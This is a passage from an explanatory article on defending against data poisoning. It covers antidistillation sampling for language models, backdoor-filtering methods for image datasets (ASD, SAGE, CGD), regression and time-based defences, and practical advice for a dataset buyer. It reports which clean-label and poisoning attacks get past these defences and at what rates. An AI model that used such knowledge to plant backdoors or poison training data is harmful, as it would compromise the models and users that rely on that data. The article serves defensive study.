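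A similar case for language models is distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher". The teacher's owner supplies all of that text, often including the step-by-step reasoning behind each answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes how the owner can make the teacher favour, at each word, choices that are still likely but would make a student worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats such methods as a generalisation of data poisoning.

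The defence also makes the teacher worse for the owner's customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling sometimes made the teacher switch languages mid-reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse at first. The researchers then trained the students further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to its own attempts. After this, the students from the two weaker settings caught up with a student that had learned from unaltered text. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher perform so badly that there was little reason to copy it.

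Rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has produced it may do less harm to the teacher's accuracy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that students trained on rewritten reasoning scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which is close to guessing, while the teacher's accuracy rose. Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier tests of distillation defences stopped before any reinforcement learning. This result may not last through that stage either, because the owner controls every word the student copies but not the answers it later works out for itself.

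## What can a defender do without a guaranteed clean majority?

When poison may outnumber the clean samples in a class, the defender needs outside information to decide which group to trust. Semi-verified learning, a theoretical framework, needs only a few trusted samples, and two practical defences also start with very few.

### Ten clean images per class

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, presented ASD, a defence that starts with ten clean images of each class. It divides the dataset into a clean pool and a polluted pool. The model learns from both images and labels in the clean pool, but only from the images in the polluted one, for which it guesses labels itself. On CIFAR-10, training takes 120 epochs:

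1. For the first 60 epochs, the clean pool contains the 100 trusted images plus the lowest-loss images of each class. That second group grows by ten images per class every five epochs.
2. For the next 30 epochs, the clean pool is the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, ASD copies the model at each epoch, trains the copy on the whole dataset with its labels, and fills the clean pool with the half of the images whose loss fell least. It then discards the copy.

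The third step recovers clean images that are hard to classify. After the second step, these images have as high a loss as the poisoned ones. One epoch of ordinary training then reduces the loss much more on the poisoned images than on these clean ones, because a trigger is easy to learn.

The model first learns what "dog" means from the trusted images, so a truck with a red square and the label "dog" has a high loss, however many such trucks there are. The second and third steps do limit how much can be poisoned, but the limit is a share of the whole dataset rather than of each class. If more than half of all the images were poisoned, the clean pool would have to contain some poisoned images.

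ASD has worked when most of a class was poisoned. Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the whole training set in their dirty-label attacks. Two of their datasets had 30 fairly small classes each, so that 5% was enough to make up most of the target class. The table shows averages over five of these attacks, and the poisoned share is calculated from the class sizes.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with ASD | Attack success with ASD |
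|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 33% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 1.2% |
| GTSRB | 47% to 90%, depending on the class | 97.4% | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | about 60% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 0.3% |
| VGGFace2 (faces), 30 people | about 60% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0.6% |

Clean-label attacks, however, can defeat ASD. In Gao and colleagues' clean-label tests, which poisoned only a quarter of the class, ASD kept attack success below 1%. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later ran ASD against three clean-label attacks that poisoned half of the target class in CIFAR-10, and two of them succeeded 89% and 99.5% of the time. This is probably because a poisoned image of a dog still shows a dog and is labelled as one, so a model that has learned from clean dog images gives it a low loss, and ASD puts it in the clean pool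 with its trigger.

When one to three of the 100 starting images were poisoned, ASD still stopped all four attacks that Gao and colleagues tried. When four were poisoned, two of the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time. Poisoned images carry the target label, so those four presumably made up 40% of the target class's ten starting images.

Gao and colleagues also offer a version for defenders who have no clean images from the dataset. It starts from 100 ImageNet pictures and kept attack success below 4% on CIFAR-10. But it learns the class names by training its last layer for one epoch on the whole poisoned dataset, so what counts as a "dog" again depends on the untrusted labels. I don't expect it to work when most of a class is poisoned, and its published tests don't include that case.

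### Learning from confirmed poison

A careful inspection finds poisoned images as well as clean ones, and most defences discard the poisoned ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Its verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones from the class under attack.

That is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares images instead. It first trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, to place images with the same label close together. For each unverified image i, it then calculates

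score(i) = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · g_j / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)), summed over the verified images j

where sim measures how similar two images are to the network, g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Against attacks that use no trigger and aim to get one chosen image misclassified, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and cut attack success to 5% or less. It discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of CIFAR-10, and 35% to 51% of the discarded images were clean. In one test, an older defence called EPIC discarded about 20,000 images to cut attack success to 5%.

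Backdoors were harder to stop. Their success rates fell from around 90% to 13% for Narcissus, and to between 27% and 46% for three versions of an attack that selects which images to poison. These rates still leave an attacker with a usable backdoor.

Han and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons only a small part of the data, and in their backdoor tests they poison 10% of one class. The score doesn't depend on how many images are poisoned, because SAGE compares each image only with the verified ones. The test that comes closest to poisoning half a class uses Tiny ImageNet, where 250 poisoned images shared a label that only 500 images carry. SAGE found 126 of the 250, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%, but a subset selected from that class would have been far from clean.

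An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so that a defender would learn little about the rest from two confirmed examples. Han and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. They expect such variety to weaken the attack, and no one has offered another answer so far.

### What it costs to verify a few images

An expert needs to check only a small number of images, and finding poisoned ones takes fewer checks when most of the class is poisoned. To find two poisoned dog pictures, the expert has to examine about 20 if 10% of the class is poisoned, but only three or four if 60% is. Finding ten clean dog pictures when 60% of the class is poisoned takes about 25 checks.

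Inspectors sometimes approve poisoned pictures. Suppose a dirty-label backdoor attack has poisoned 60% of the dog class and the inspectors make mistakes as often as those Zeng and colleagues hired. About 15% of the pictures they approve would then be poisoned. A set of ten approved pictures from that class would have about a 1 in 20 chance of containing four or more poisoned ones, the number at which ASD began to fail.

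With a clean-label attack, the same inspectors would do little better than guess, so roughly six of the ten dog photographs they approved would be poisoned. Quick visual checks are therefore little use, and the defender needs either forensic work on each file or photographs from a source the attacker couldn't reach. Ten new photographs of dogs are easy to take, but ten of tumours or aircraft parts may not be.

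### A model trained on other data

A defender can also use a model trained by someone else to judge whether an image fits its label. CLIP can match a photograph to a class name, such as "dog", without further training, and it classifies 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly this way. Xu and colleagues' method, CGD, uses CLIP to check the labels in a poisoned dataset.

CGD gives each image two scores. The first is −log p(label | image) according to CLIP. If CLIP gives a truck a 0.1% chance of being a dog, a truck labelled "dog" scores 6.9, while a real dog that CLIP recognises with 95% confidence scores 0.05. Xu and colleagues call this an entropy score, though it is the ordinary loss on the given label. The second score is the same quantity computed with a model trained on the suspect data for five epochs. A very low second score suggests a trigger, as it does in ABL.

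The method then ranks all the images by each score:

- An image counts as clean if it is outside the highest 20% by CLIP's score and outside the lowest 20% by the other model's.
- It counts as poisoned if it is in the highest 10% by CLIP's score or the lowest 10% by the other model's.
- CGD leaves the remaining images out.

Finally, it fine-tunes the backdoored model on the clean group, makes the model unlearn the labels of the poisoned group, and moves its predictions on that group closer to CLIP's. Splitting the data and fine-tuning the model together take less than three minutes on CIFAR-10.

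Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Xu and colleagues also used the clean group, about 70% of the data, as the clean data for four older defences. These defences kept attack success at 20% or less in 35 of 44 cases, compared with 23 of 44 when they used a guaranteed clean 5% of the training set instead.

Dirty-label attacks have tested CGD with far more than half of a class poisoned. At the 5% overall poisoning rate that Xu and colleagues used, about 83% of the target class is poisoned on CIFAR-100 and 91% on Tiny ImageNet. Average attack success stayed at 0.3% or below for every type of dirty-label attack. The thresholds limit how much poison CGD can handle, but again the limit applies to the whole dataset. CLIP's score can exclude only a fifth of the images, or 10,000 in CIFAR-10, and any false labels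 beyond that number stay in unless the second score catches them.

CLIP should even be able to sort out the half-swapped dog and cat labels that defeat any method using only the data.

CLIP helps little against clean-label attacks because the labels are correct. When Xu and colleagues used CLIP's score alone, these attacks still succeeded 46% of the time. The second score cut this to nearly zero with half of the class poisoned, but it works only if the model learns the trigger quickly. In another test, the researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, which for a clean-label attack is as many images as the target class contains. CGD removed the backdoors, but for two of the three attacks accuracy was about 84% with or without it, roughly what one would expect from a model that never learned one of the ten classes.

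#### When the outside model is weak or poisoned

A defender who uses CGD has to trust whoever trained CLIP. One risk is that CLIP performs poorly on the defender's type of images. It recognises only 13.4% of the house numbers in the SVHN dataset, hardly better than guessing, and the BPP attack succeeded there 100% of the time despite CGD. Using a CLIP model with different training data, which recognised 38.8%, reduced the attack's success rate to 2.6%. On medical images, a version of CLIP made for medicine reduced attack success from 69.5% to 6.1%.

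The other risk is that someone has poisoned CLIP too. Xu and colleagues tested CLIP with a different trigger from the dataset's, with the same trigger but another target class, and with the same trigger and target. In the last case, CLIP would also label a truck with the attacker's square as a dog. Attack success was still at most 0.6% in all three cases, because the second score detected the poison.

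That reassurance applies only to BadNets, whose fixed square is among the easiest triggers to detect by its loss. When Xu and colleagues stopped using CLIP's score, attacks that vary the trigger from image to image or add misleading extra samples succeeded 58% of the time. A CLIP model poisoned to score such samples as clean might do as much harm, but nobody has published a test of this. A defender can partly guard against it by repeating the split with a model from another developer, because an attacker would then have to poison both models with a matching trigger. CGD also worked with SigLIP and ImageBind in place of CLIP, with average attack success of 2.3% and 1.5%.

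### Not having to guess how much is poisoned

Unlike many defences, BayesClean doesn't require the user to specify how much of the data is poisoned. It also needs no trusted samples. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a defence for regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class.

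BayesClean fits a Bayesian linear model to all the data. For each input x, the model gives both a predicted value and a variance:

σ²(x) = noise variance + xᵀ Σ x

The first term measures how widely the data scatter around the fitted line, and the second measures how uncertain the line is (Σ is the covariance of the model's parameters). BayesClean accepts points within 0.5σ of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments it rejected the flagged points too. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the scatter, so the band widens automatically as the attack grows.

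A fixed band has an advantage over TRIM, an older defence that keeps a set number of points with the smallest errors. Once enough poison has pulled the line towards it, clean points have the larger errors and TRIM discards them. In one artificial example this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points. On four real datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, BayesClean did better than most of the methods it was compared with once poison exceeded 20% to 30%.

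The tests of BayesClean stop at 45% poisoned data, and there is good reason to doubt that it works above 50%. It derives both its line and its band from the poisoned data, so if 60% of the points follow the attacker's line, it will probably centre its band there. A defence that needs no estimate of how much data is poisoned can still depend on a clean majority.

### Limiting the attacker's time instead of the number of samples

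If adding samples is nearly free, a limit on their number protects nobody. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, put the limit on time. Each sample has a date on which it became available, and the attacker can add or remove any number of samples but can't set their dates directly. Two quantities describe an attack:

earliness = date when collection ends − date of the first poisoned sample + 1

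duration = date of the last poisoned sample − date of the first + 1

An attack from March to May on data collected until December has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three.

Their defence trains a new model each month on the latest month or months of data, and the most recent models vote. Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on a single month, and an attack began eight months before the end of collection. The attack can have corrupted at most the eight newest models. If 13 of the 16 older models predict "politics" and three predict "travel", the attacker's eight votes can't change the result, even if every sample in those eight months was poisoned.

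If an attack lasts for a limited time, the proof has to hold wherever in the two years the attack falls. Training each model on several months of data makes this harder, because a three-month attack reaches five models if each one uses three months.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 *HuffPost* headlines, predicting which of 41 sections each appeared in. With 24 models, each trained on a single month of data, a sizeable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months in advance, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was only 54% without it.

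The proof holds even when a class is entirely poisoned in the affected months. But the vote protects predictions without identifying clean samples, and it still needs most of the months to be clean. An attacker who starts two years early controls all 24 models. The defender also has to have recorded the dates. A dataset that arrives in one delivery has only one trustworthy date, and a picture that an attacker swaps in through an expired domain keeps the listing date of the picture it replaced.

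### Caps, records and counts

A cap on submissions per contributor works in a similar way, by making the attacker acquire accounts instead of samples. If honest contributors submit 5,000 clean dog pictures and nobody may submit more than 50, an attacker needs 101 accounts to outnumber the clean pictures, instead of the one account that would be enough without the cap.

Wang and Feizi note the objection that one attacker can pose as many users. Sensors raise the same problem even without false accounts. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that industrial devices often come from only a few suppliers and share weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many more with almost no extra effort. The defender can respond by limiting the data accepted from each source that is harder to duplicate, such as a verified customer instead of an account, or a manufacturer instead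 of a device.

Records of where each sample came from are useful once the defender has confirmed a few poisoned samples by other means. If four poisoned dog samples all came from the same contractor, the defender can remove everything that contractor supplied, including poison no detector would find. An attacker can respond by spreading the poison over many sources, but the caps on each source then limit how much poison each one can add. The records don't reveal poison by themselves, and even a fingerprint doesn't help if the file was already poisoned when the fingerprint was recorded, or if the seller wrote the record.

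Checking class sizes costs almost nothing, but it misses attackers who alter images in place.

### A suspicious class in a purchased dataset

Suppose a buyer has 50,000 photographs in ten classes of 5,000. All the dog photographs came from one contractor, whom the buyer has reason to distrust, and the rest came from several others. Meta-Sift is unsuitable for the dog class because it failed when only half of a class was poisoned.

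The buyer should start by checking ten random images labelled as dogs. If most of the labels in the class are false, this would almost certainly reveal it. CLIP can then check all 5,000 labels in minutes.

If many labels are false, sorting the data is reasonable. CGD and ASD have both stopped dirty-label attacks with 60% or more of a class poisoned. For ASD, the buyer should supply the ten dogs from their own photographs instead of approving ten from the suspect class.

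If the labels all look right, the buyer has learned very little, because they would also look right in a clean-label attack. The evidence for sorting is much weaker against these attacks. ASD failed against two of three with half of the class poisoned, SAGE left usable backdoors at 10%, and CGD depends on the trigger being quick to learn. I would discard all 5,000 dog pictures. Only one class is suspect, so replacing it costs about a tenth of what the dataset did, and the buyer keeps the other 45,000 pictures.

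A buyer who needs a base set of only 1,000 images can spend even less. Meta-Sift can select 900 images from the other nine classes, provided most of each class is clean, and the buyer can photograph dogs for the remaining 100.

The defender should split the replacement order of dog images equally among three unconnected suppliers. One dishonest supplier could then poison at most 33% of the class, which is below the 40% at which Meta-Sift still returned only clean images. Two suppliers working together could still poison a majority of it.
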